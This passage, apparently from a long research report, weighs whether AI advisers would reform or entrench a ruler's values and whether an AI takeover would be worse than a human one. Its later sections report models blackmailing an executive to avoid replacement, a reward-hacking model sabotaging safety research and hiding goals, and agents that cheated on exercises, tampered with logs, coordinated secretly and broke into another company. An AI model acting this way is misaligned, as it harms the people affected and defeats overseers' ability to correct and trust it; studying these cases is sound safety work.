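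This argument is convincing for a near-best future but less so for common-sense utopia. Humans might converge on valuing happy lives, friendship and freedom because evolution gave them similar needs, but still disagree about what to do with distant galaxies. Aliens or AI systems with different needs might not value friendship at all. So a human who took power and reflected well could be much more likely than an alien to give people good lives, but no more likely to make the best use of everything else.

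In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the future's expected value at less than 1 per cent of what it could be if humanity survives. He now puts it at 5 to 10 per cent, leaving aside futures that contain enormous suffering. Most of his optimism comes from the hope that some people will reach the right values and bargain with the rest, since he still doesn't expect most people to agree.

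## Whether superintelligent advisers would improve or entrench controllers' values

No real controller will have unlimited time or avoid every error of reasoning. But a future controller might have an AI adviser far wiser than any human, which could do much of the reflecting for him. To end up with better values, he would still have to do four things himself:

1. ask the adviser what he should want, and not only how to get what he already wants;
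2. choose an adviser that is free to disagree with him;
3. understand its answer, or have a good reason to trust it;
4. act on it.

If he fails at any step, his values stay as they were. If he has a 70 per cent chance of passing each step once he reaches it, his chance of passing all four is 24 per cent (0.7⁴). At 50 per cent per step, it is 6 per cent. These numbers are invented, and a ruler who lived for thousands of years could try more than once, but they illustrate how someone could be fairly open-minded at every step and still probably not change.

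### What a wise adviser could offer

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggests that philosophy has made slow progress because human brains are badly suited to it. He compares the most celebrated philosophers to "dogs walking on their hind legs" because he thinks they can barely do philosophy at all. If he is right, a better mind might quickly settle questions that have divided people for centuries.

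Forethought thinks AI will probably become better at ethical reasoning than any human and raise considerations nobody has thought of. Each person might be able to run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years and starting from a different point. A controller could then see which of their views survived almost every reflection and which depended on the starting point.

Advisers could also correct factual mistakes, which would help even if there are no moral truths to discover. In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, talking to an AI system reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A ruler who persecuted a minority because he wrongly thought it was planning a revolt might stop once he knew the truth. But correcting the mistake works only if it is his real reason. Leopold II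 knew enough about the Congo to hide what was happening there, so better information would probably not have stopped him.

### From advice to action

Many controllers might never ask what they should want. Forethought observes that people today don't act as if they could be profoundly ignorant about morality. They like certain things, including their own power, and want more of them. A ruler like this would ask his adviser how to keep his position or enrich his country, and good advice would help him do that without improving his values.

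A controller who did seek advice might choose an adviser that would never tell him he was fundamentally wrong. Politicians today pick advisers who broadly share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice. This is reasonable, because voters elected them to carry out a programme and they have little time to argue about first principles. A controller with the same habit might choose an AI that took for granted his religion or the overriding importance of his nation. He could then reflect for years within those limits and honestly believe he was looking for the truth.

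A ruler might also struggle to understand the adviser's answer. Forethought imagines trying to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. Even a very intelligent priest would first have to learn about computers, companies and much else. Similarly, an argument that would convince a ruler after a million years of thought may not convince him in an afternoon. He could trust the adviser's conclusion without following the argument, but he would need some way of knowing that it deserved his trust.

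The last step is to act, which Forethought illustrates with a birthday present. Suppose you want to buy your partner a gift, but suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you could no longer justify putting your partner's interests above a stranger's. You would probably buy the gift anyway. Forethought suspects that most people would reject the idea of such reflection, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or find their wiser self undesirably alien.

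Refusing to follow the wiser self in this example seems loving rather than selfish. Someone who gave up every attachment as soon as a clever adviser argued against it would be dangerous in a different way, because the stubbornness that makes people ignore good moral arguments also protects them from bad ones.

### Whether moral study changes conduct

Professional ethicists ask moral questions for a living, read people who disagree with them and understand the arguments. If these steps were enough to improve conduct, ethicists should behave better than other professors.

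*The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) combined 17 measures of behaviour, including whether professors voted, answered emails from students, gave blood and left rubbish behind at conferences. Ethicists broke the relevant norm in 20.8 per cent of 8,477 observations, and other philosophers did so in 21.1 per cent of 9,568. Ethicists looked worse on one measure, which covered library books that were off the shelf. Of these, 8.5 per cent of the ethics books were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7 per cent of other philosophy books.

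In a survey of 573 professors, 60 per cent of ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of professors in other subjects. But 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 per cent of the other philosophers and 45 per cent of the professors in other subjects. Ethicists also reported giving more to charity than other philosophers did. Yet promising ethicists a 10-dollar donation to charity for completing the survey did not make them more likely to reply.

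Most of these measures concern small matters, and someone who forgets to return a library book might still refuse to take part in an atrocity. In Schwitzgebel's preliminary data on Nazi Germany, however, ethicists seem to have been no more likely than other professors to have stayed out of the Nazi Party. Ethicists might also have behaved worse if they had never studied ethics. Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019) describes a later survey of 417 German-speaking professors by Philipp Schönegger and another researcher. The survey mostly confirmed the earlier result, but the ethicists in it reported eating less meat as well as disapproving of it more.

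Experiments with students avoid the problem that ethicists choose their own subject. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer divided 1,332 philosophy students in California into two groups. One group read a short article against eating factory-farmed meat and discussed it for 50 minutes, while the other did the same with an article on charity. The researchers then checked 13,642 campus restaurant receipts from 495 of the students. In the meat group, the share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent. In the charity group, it stayed at 52 per cent.

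Schwitzgebel had predicted no detectable effect, which makes the result more convincing. But the assignment was only partly random, and all the teachers in the meat group were vegetarians, so students may have been responding to their teachers more than to the argument. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2021) reports a second experiment, which used teachers with a variety of diets. Meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent of all purchases, though the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students who took the classes.

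It is unclear how long such changes last. Andrew Jalil and colleagues gave economics students a talk on the climate and health effects of meat, and the share of their meals containing meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, the share returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year. But Jalil's team published a longer follow-up in 2023 in which the reduction lasted three years.

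Most attempts to change what people eat have achieved less. In *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, Green and colleagues pooled 41 randomised studies and found an average effect of 0.07 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. In *Evaluation 2*, Jan (2025) criticises the analysis for its handling of missing data and its exclusion of small studies, so the exact figure is doubtful.

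These studies suggest that moral arguments can change behaviour, but usually only a little, and less than they change opinions. A controller of vast resources might respond more strongly, because doing the right thing could mean giving up a billionth of his wealth rather than a favourite meal. This would not help if he had to give up power or revenge.

### Whether deliberation changes views

Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised, test whether ordinary people change their minds when they have good information and time to talk. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and give them balanced briefing papers. The participants then discuss the issues in small moderated groups, question experts from different sides and answer the same survey again.

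Electricity companies in Texas held eight deliberative polls in the late 1990s. The share of customers willing to pay a little more each month for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent on average. The companies invested in wind power, and in 1999 the state passed a law requiring more renewable energy. In 2019 Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend. Support among Republicans for admitting fewer refugees fell from about two-thirds to about a third, while a control group that stayed at home changed much less.

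So people can change their views substantially in a few days, even on divisive subjects. But the organisers carefully chose who was in each room and what they read. By contrast, in 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had about 60 people in Colorado discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions with others of similar politics. Groups from liberal Boulder moved further left on these issues, and groups from conservative Colorado Springs moved further right. A controller who chose his own advisers would probably be in a similar position to the Colorado groups.

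AI systems could help run fairer discussions. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues reported experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, in which an AI system wrote statements meant to express a group's common ground. Participants preferred these to human mediators' statements 56 per cent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. This is encouraging for groups that want to agree, but less so for the case of a sole ruler, who doesn't need anyone's agreement.

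### Persuasion without improvement

Advice can change someone's mind without improving their values. In a 2023 experiment, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues showed 767 Americans advice from ChatGPT on whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of the advice favoured the sacrifice and some opposed it. Readers tended to move towards whichever answer they saw, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. About 80 per cent said they would have given the same answer without the advice.

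AI systems have since become more persuasive than skilled humans, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap.

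The advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The AI's replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54 and took about a minute and a half to write. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. They also found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and that people could hardly tell which speakers were making things up. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other experiments in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories as well as to abandon them.

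Persuasion can affect actions too. In the fourth experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7. An AI adviser could presumably make a controller more generous in the same way, but it could also use the same skill to persuade him to spend money on something useless or cruel.

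Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on their political views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. So one conversation is less likely to permanently corrupt or reform a ruler. But a ruler might talk to his adviser every day for decades, and nobody has tested what that would do.

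If a controller is open to persuasion, whoever trains his adviser can influence what he values, perhaps without his noticing. Resisting persuasion would also mean resisting correction. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which AI systems persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. Listening only to evidence therefore wouldn't be enough to protect the controller, since an adviser could mislead him by choosing which true facts to present.

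A ruler might do better by consulting two advisers that argue against each other. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI systems defend opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judges had not read. The judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without any help, so the debates gave the correct side some advantage. But the story settled which answer was right, and nobody could check in the same way whether a debate had led a ruler to better values.

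### Flattery

An adviser might leave a controller's values unchanged because the controller prefers to hear that he is right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They selected posts whose writers the community had blamed, but the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases.

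In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical AI system. Those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. The experiment had no control group without advice, so some of the difference may have come from the critical system making people more willing to apologise, which would be an encouraging sign about honest advisers.

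However, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in an earlier version of the paper that participants rated the flattering system's answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the system more and were more willing to use it again. The flattering system was also less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel. In a separate experiment, flattery worked equally well whether people thought the advice came from a human or an AI, and it worked better on people who considered the adviser objective. A controller who regarded his adviser as wiser than any human might therefore be especially susceptible to its flattery.

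Companies can reduce flattery if they want to. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too eager to please. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested are now old, and newer ones may flatter less. But users themselves prefer flattery, and a ruler who can replace his adviser at any time can keep choosing the one he likes best.

Flattery about values is harder for a ruler to detect than flattery about facts, because events don't expose it. In 1958 Chinese officials exaggerated grain harvests to please Mao, and the famine that followed showed that their reports were false, but only after millions had died. If advisers wrongly assured a ruler that digital minds don't matter, his economy would still grow as expected, and nothing would ever show him his mistake.

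### Advisers built to defend a creed

An adviser built to flatter the controller would approve of any change in his values, so if he became kinder it would praise his kindness. An adviser built to defend a creed would try to stop him from changing, and might criticise him harshly, for example by telling a religious ruler that his new sympathy for unbelievers was a temptation he had to resist. That ruler's adviser could often disagree with him without ever giving him a serious argument against his religion.

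Governments and companies already influence which views AI systems express. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI said the searches were a way of aligning the model's answers with its maker's views, and changed the model's instructions. Nobody seems to have planned this behavior, which suggests that an adviser could end up defending its owner's opinions by accident.

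Karnofsky expects some believers to want an AI like this, and he recalls Carl Shulman asking whether AI will make us wiser or "more powerfully insane". *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* also quotes Karnofsky as doubting that it would be enough for an AI to do what its owner would have asked for with more knowledge. He thinks some people would still want to do terrible things.

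The experiments on persuasion give more reason to worry about this danger. In the past, a believer with doubts might have met a critic who argued better than his priest or party secretary. A superintelligent adviser defending the creed could answer every critic instantly and at great length, and the believer probably could not tell good answers from bad ones. His doubts could still return if he found another adviser, so the creed would be safest if he had no access to one.

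### Preventing later doubt

A controller could also change himself so that he would never want a different adviser. With advanced enough technology, he might edit his own brain to make a belief permanent, or give control to an AI copy of himself whose beliefs could not change. No one can do either yet, so there is no evidence about how many people would choose to.

A controller might think it reasonable at the time to prevent his values from changing. If he wants above all to glorify his nation, he will think that a future self who no longer cared about it would waste everything he had built. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with goals would usually try to protect those goals from change for the same reason. Most people are less single-minded, and many hope to grow wiser with age, but a fanatic who considers doubt a sin might welcome a way to remove his doubts.

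This also weakens the hope that a long-lived ruler would eventually adopt better values. Suppose he has a 1 per cent chance of a change of heart each year. If he has no way to make his present values permanent, he has about a 63 per cent chance of changing within a century. But if he also has a 5 per cent chance each year of making them permanent, the chance that he ever changes is only about 1 in 6.

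Decent rulers might also want to limit what their future selves can do, given the evidence that power can corrupt honest people. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that he will lose his ideals as he ages, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He asks her to promise never to revoke it, even if he later begs her to.

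The nobleman fixes what will happen to his land, but he can still think about whether he was right, and he leaves the final decision to his wife. If he later discovered that the gift would harm the peasants, he could try to persuade her to stop it. A ruler who made his own beliefs permanent and answered to nobody could not discover such a mistake, and nobody else could correct it.

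## Whether AI systems would be better controllers than people

A human ruler could keep bad values forever, whoever advised him. An AI system that took power for itself might rule better or worse than a person would. Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, though he isn't confident in his note's conclusions. One early reader thought the same arguments supported the opposite view.

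Bales points out that it matters who would lose power, since a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a democracy losing it. He also distinguishes domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, from incapacitation, in which people can no longer build good lives. An AI ruler that kept everyone healthy, free from want and busy with their friends might dominate people without incapacitating them. Davidson compares rulers mainly by how well they would treat others and use the world's resources.

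### Why AI might have better values

Davidson compares what shaped human minds with what shapes AI systems. Selfishness often helped our ancestors when they could get away with it, so evolution gave people strong selfish instincts. People also learn from experience that bad behaviour sometimes benefits them. AI developers, by contrast, choose what to reward. They first train a model on a huge amount of text, including plenty of cruelty and deceit. People then rate its answers, preferring those that seem helpful, honest and kind, and further training makes such answers more common. Developers can also monitor a model far more closely than parents can monitor a child.

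Davidson thinks that the AI models of early 2025 already met human moral standards better than most people do. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to be too competent to make extremely harmful mistakes, such as mishandling a rival's threats. A human ruler could avoid these mistakes by following AI advice, so this advantage is less certain.

When Davidson posted the note on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, one reader objected that evolution didn't only make people selfish. For example, people often offer half in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. The reader expected AI agents with the same temptations as humans to behave much like humans. Davidson replied that bad behaviour would damage an AI company's reputation far more than one person's, because it would reflect on millions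 of copies. But an AI ruler would have no customers to lose, so a company's concern for its reputation would help only if it led the company to give its AI good values that lasted.

Davidson's own main doubt is that training is changing. Developers increasingly train models on long tasks, such as coding, and score the results automatically. This could give models drives to make progress every minute, use resources well and ignore anything the task doesn't require. An AI ruler with these drives might do little that people would value. He suggests training models in simulated companies, where they would have to treat colleagues and customers well while finishing the work.

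### Comparing only those who would seize power

Davidson compares the people who would try to take over the world with the AI systems that would, because the average person or AI system might not try.

Suppose everyone has a score for how good their values are. Human scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation, or spread, of 1. AI scores have a mean of 1, because of their kinder training, and a spread of 2, because we know much less about what future systems will value. If only those who score below −1 would seize power, about 16 per cent of each group would do so. The average score of the part of a bell curve more than one standard deviation below the mean is about 1.525 standard deviations below it. The averages among those who would seize power are therefore:

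- humans: 0 − 1.525 × 1 ≈ −1.5
- AI systems: 1 − 1.525 × 2 ≈ −2.1

In this example, AI systems are better than humans on average, but the AI systems that would seize power are worse than the humans who would. The figures are invented, and the result depends on AI scores having a wider spread than human scores. If AI scores also had a spread of 1, only about 2 per cent of AI systems would seize power, and they would average about −1.4, slightly better than the humans who would seize power.

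The spread for people reflects real differences in their values, whereas much of the spread for AI systems reflects our ignorance of theirs. A million copies of one system might all have good values or all have bad ones. Better ways of examining AI systems before anyone relies on them could narrow the AI spread, even without changing the average.

Davidson then questions the cutoff. Whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for laws and other people's rights than on what they want the future to contain. An AI might care about human welfare and take over because it thought it could promote welfare better than we can. Its developers might have partly succeeded in giving it good values even though they failed to make it accept human control.

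Suppose the least restrained 16 per cent of each group seize power, and restraint correlates with good values. The means and spreads are the same as before.

| Correlation between restraint and good values | Average human who seizes power | Average AI that seizes power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.66 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |

The AI does better than the human if the correlation is below about 0.66 in both groups. The correlation could also differ between the groups. It may be high for humans, because the dark traits that make people willing to seize power also tend to make them callous. It may be lower for AI systems, since some researchers think that accepting human control is unnatural for a capable mind with goals and so especially hard to train. Nobody has measured either correlation.

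All this assumes that the AI seizes power against people's wishes. If people instead gave up control little by little (gradual disempowerment), the AI systems that ended up in charge might never have disobeyed anyone. In that case, we could not infer anything about their values from a willingness to seize power.

### What a takeover would reveal about AI training

Several LessWrong readers thought that Davidson had underestimated how strongly an AI takeover would suggest that alignment is hard. Alignment is the task of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend, and researchers don't know how hard it is. If it is easy, even an AI that took over would probably be fairly kind, but if it is hard, the AI's goals could be almost anything. If the two cases were equally likely, and AI took over in 2 per cent of the easy cases and 40 per cent of the hard ones, a takeover would mean about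 a 95 per cent chance (0.40 ÷ 0.42) that alignment was hard.

Davidson's argument therefore depends on a good chance that AI would take over even if alignment were easy, or that AI systems would have decent goals even if alignment were hard. An alignment researcher who read the argument guessed that Davidson would be right if developers only trained models to predict text and then trained them a little on human ratings. But he expected developers to rely much more on rewarding models for results, which he thought would make alignment much harder.

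Good behaviour during training may also reveal very little about an AI system's goals. A capable system whose goals differed from those its developers intended would have a reason to behave perfectly until it could take over, because developers would change it if it behaved badly. Training would then reward the same behaviour whatever the system's goals were.

Davidson doubts that those goals would be alien. He thinks the world divides naturally into concepts such as happiness and friendship, which both humans and AI systems learn. Readers replied that systems often learn goals their trainers never intended. For example, an image classifier meant to identify tumours learned to look for the measuring rulers in the pictures. Ordinary-language descriptions of parts of a network also often fail when researchers test them by replacing a part with something that follows its description. These failures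 don't fully refute Davidson, because an AI could understand human concepts and still pursue the wrong goal.

### Whether a human ruler would at least keep people alive

Another objection is that AI would be more likely to cause human extinction. Almost nobody wants humanity to die out, and most of what people want involves other people, whether they want to be loved or feared. A second reader answered that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them. If Hitler could have replaced everyone on Earth with beings he preferred, he might have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity. AI companions could also become funnier, kinder and more attractive than human ones, which would remove another reason to keep people alive.

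Human rule might still be easier to recover from than AI rule. A dictator can die, fall in love or change his mind, and his children may be kinder than he is. Davidson replied that a human who seized power would ask an AI how to secure it. If the dictator succeeds in securing his power, human rule loses much of this advantage. If he fails, some humans would still be alive to build something better, which might not be true after an AI takeover.

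One reader expected a human dictator to do most of his harm nearby, because cruel people focus on those around them and rarely have strong wishes about distant galaxies. Most of the universe might then turn out well. But a ruler's ideological goals could extend to every galaxy, and if he had no plans for the distant ones, somebody else would still have to use them well.

### Whether an AI ruler would create anything of value

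The traditional worry about AI rulers is that they would create a future with no value, as in the standard example of an AI that turns all available matter into paperclips. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the argument that even goals fairly close to human ones could produce a world about as bad as an empty universe. Davidson wrote in the first version of his note that an AI might do nothing of value, and that a human would be less likely to do so.

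Yudkowsky argues that small differences in goals might matter a great deal. A mind that valued everything humans do except variety might repeat one perfect experience forever. One that did not value consciousness might build a civilisation with no conscious beings to enjoy it. Goals that lead to the same choices about ordinary matters, such as hospitals, can also lead to different choices about how to use a galaxy.

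Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), asks why this argument should apply only to AI. Some of his friends would choose a future spent in experience machines, which give people pleasant illusions, but Yudkowsky considers such a future an almost total loss. If any small difference in values were enough to ruin the future, most people would be "paperclippers" to one another. Someone might even distrust the person he would become after reading a good book. Carlsmith rejects this conclusion and thinks many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. But anyone who trusts human rulers needs a reason to think that differences between people matter less than differences between people and AI.

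Similar brains and upbringings might be such a reason, at least for common-sense utopia. The argument from small differences may also be exaggerated. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, points out that a human face looks very wrong without a nose, but AI systems that learn to draw faces almost never leave the nose out. Likewise, the errors that training produces in an AI's values may be less drastic than leaving out consciousness. However, an AI can be trained to draw faces on millions of examples, and nobody has an example of a near-best future for it to copy.

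It also matters whether the AI would kill people or only waste resources. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding humans who spend all their spare money on paperclips. Most liberals would let them. An AI ruler with the same tastes and the same respect for others might leave people the solar system and fill the other galaxies with paperclips. People could then have something like common-sense utopia, though if value grows in proportion to the resources used well, the AI would have wasted nearly everything.

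A ruler who wanted only to create as much pleasure as possible might kill everyone and use their atoms to build minds that produce pleasure more efficiently. So good long-term goals alone would not make any ruler safe, human or AI. Carlsmith thinks a ruler also needs what he calls niceness, which includes giving some weight to what other beings want, even when their goals seem pointless.

A future without value would still be better than one full of torture. Suppose the best future is worth 1 and an AI ruler's future is worth 0, the same as extinction. A human ruler's future is worth 0.1 in 99 cases out of 100, but in the remaining case the ruler is a sadist or a fanatic. If that ruler's future is worth −1, the human average is about 0.09, and the human is the better choice. If it is twenty times as bad, the average is about −0.1, and the AI is better. The choice may therefore depend on a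 small chance of a horrific human ruler and on how much weight one gives to extreme suffering.

AI rulers might also pose this danger. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor warned in 2017 that an AI merely indifferent to suffering could, like an indifferent human ruler, create huge numbers of suffering minds because they were efficient workers.

### Which AI systems would be good successors

Paul Christiano asked in 2018 when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He calls an AI aligned if it tries to do what its operators want. He calls an unaligned AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and a future with aligned AI is worth 1, a future controlled by a good successor must be worth at least 0.9.

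His rough guess was that an unaligned AI pursuing its own goals would recover about 25 per cent of the value lost by failing to align it, though he said more thought could change this to 0 or more than 90 per cent. At 25 per cent, a typical unaligned AI would fall far short of being a good successor, but some unaligned AIs could still be good successors.

Christiano disputes the view, which many people hold, that we should be happy for AI systems to flourish in their own way, as parents are for their children. He argues that we could just as well compare AI systems to corporations. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the galaxies pursuing something like profit, and this might have no value. He also separates the question of whether an AI deserves kindness from the question of whether it should rule, because an AI might suffer terribly and still have awful plans for the universe. Developers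 could design AI systems to win our sympathy, which would make it harder to refuse them power.

Christiano uses a thought experiment to show that some unaligned AI might qualify. He imagines simulating evolution until it produces a civilisation, then giving that civilisation control of the real world. If every civilisation at risk of destroying itself did this, they would in effect exchange worlds, and all of them might prefer that to a 10 per cent chance of extinction. Selfish civilisations could accept a new world without offering their own, so the simulators would first test whether a civilisation would make the same offer to others.

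Christiano considers this plan hopelessly impractical and describes the argument as completely insane. One reader objected that such a civilisation would be acceptable only because it probably shared our values, which would make it aligned in every way that mattered. This is largely a dispute about what "aligned" means. An AI could be worth trusting because of how it treats others, even if nobody had designed it to obey.

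Christiano still strongly prefers aligned AI, because it would leave people time to think before they did anything irreversible. That reason holds only if the people in control are willing to think. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad doubt that developers should align AI with human preferences, since some humans are sociopaths and sadists. An AI that perfectly obeyed a sadist would be aligned in Christiano's sense, but a kind AI that disobeyed the sadist would be much better for everyone else.

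*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that many people assume the worst because they picture a paperclip maximiser, while real unaligned systems might be much less strange. AI systems learn from human writing, which is a reason to expect them to resemble people to some degree, but that writing includes the ideas of fanatics and tyrants, so the systems could resemble them too.

### The character developers aim for

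In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models. In it, Anthropic asks them to have good values of their own, but for now to give higher priority to not undermining human oversight, because training might have given them bad values without anyone noticing. Anthropic also asks them to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, as soldiers and officials have sometimes refused. Carlsmith now works on Claude's values at Anthropic, though he wrote his two essays on human and AI values before he joined.

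OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, relies more on instructions. It sets out whose instructions take priority and forbids models from adopting extra goals such as avoiding shutdown or gathering computing power.

Both companies want systems that accept human control, and neither document describes an AI that rules. An AI that seized power would therefore have departed from its intended character in at least one important way. Someone who admires the character described in these documents can't assume that an AI ruler would resemble it.

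### How models have behaved

In early tests, models often seemed at least as kind as people. GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, compared with about 37 per cent for humans. But the models had no use for money, so they gave up nothing by being generous.

Results from ordinary use are similar. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Saffron Huang and colleagues at Anthropic analysed hundreds of thousands of conversations with Claude. The values Claude expressed most often were practical ones such as helpfulness and professionalism, and it strongly resisted users' values in about 3 per cent of the conversations. Anthropic was studying its own product, mostly in conversations where users wanted help.

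In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred. More capable models chose more consistently, as if they were ranking outcomes on a single scale of value. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Nobody had set out to train these preferences. However, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in the same year that small changes in format can change models' answers to surveys of values, so GPT-4o's answers may not reflect stable values.

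Models have also behaved badly when threatened with replacement. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models access to the emails of an invented company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 per cent of trials, and several models from other companies did so in about 80 per cent or more. The researchers had deliberately left few other ways to avoid replacement, so these figures don't show how often models would do this in a real office.

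Another experiment supports Davidson's worry about automated rewards. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model which learned to cheat on programming tasks also started sabotaging safety research and reasoning about hiding its goals. Standard safety training made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when carrying out tasks by itself.

A much larger case occurred outside the laboratory in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message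 board, and about 700 joined the attack.

Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) explains in a summary with the same title that the agents found a way to cheat on the exercises within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. This suggests that they wanted a good score and had no wish to rule anyone. But they disregarded their limits and another company's property to get it, and organised on a large scale without permission.

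One agent refused to take part and called the activity malicious. In the LessWrong discussion of the *Brief independent investigation*, one reader wanted people to honour agents like this one by name, and another criticised OpenAI for giving the investigators very restricted access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants independent researchers to find out what "motives" lay behind the worst incidents and how training produced those motives.

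### Why good assistants might make bad rulers

Even if AI assistants never misbehaved, they might still make bad rulers. Developers watch them and can retrain them or switch them off. Leopold II governed Belgium fairly well under much weaker constraints. An AI that controlled the world would have escaped all of its developers' constraints.

Ordinary work also rarely offers a chance to seize power. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, another of Carlsmith's essays, uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could succeed in going rogue. If a model behaved well in a million randomly chosen office tasks, we could be fairly confident that it would misbehave in fewer than about 3 in a million tasks of the same kind. But if none of those tasks offered it control of an army, we would learn very little from them about what it would do with one.

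Developers could pretend to offer a model real power and see what it did, but the model might realise it was being tested, and more capable models will probably be harder to fool. In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the trials where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded it was being evaluated.

LessWrong readers disagreed about whether a model that acts kindly really is kind. One compared Claude to an alien who has learned that humans will kill it if it isn't nice. Another answered that if a model plays the same role in every relevant situation, that role is its character. This is a reasonable way to judge an assistant, but ruling the world would be a new situation, and nobody knows whether a model would play the same role in it.

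An AI system may also be a good assistant without having the values a ruler would need. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that safe AI systems don't need long-term goals that we would be happy to see them pursue to the extreme. Being slightly too fond of tidy plans might lead a ruler to reorganise billions of lives, but it would be only a minor nuisance in an assistant.

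Past conduct is weak evidence about human rulers too, and AI systems are in some ways easier to study. Researchers can run thousands of copies of a model through the same situation, change one detail at a time and examine its internal workings, which they can't do with a president. One reader suggested giving power to an AI that could no longer change, so that power couldn't corrupt it. But it would have to start with good values, because it could never learn that it had been wrong.

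## Whether sharing power widely would lead to better use of resources

It would be risky to let any one person or AI system rule alone. Many people sharing power might use resources better than a sole ruler would, even if none of them were kinder or wiser, because they could agree to pay for things that each values a little but nobody would buy alone.

### Why selfish people might vote for a tax

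Paul Christiano imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant and cares about himself as much as about all the peasants put together. Everyone's welfare rises with the logarithm of their income, so an extra dollar does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble.

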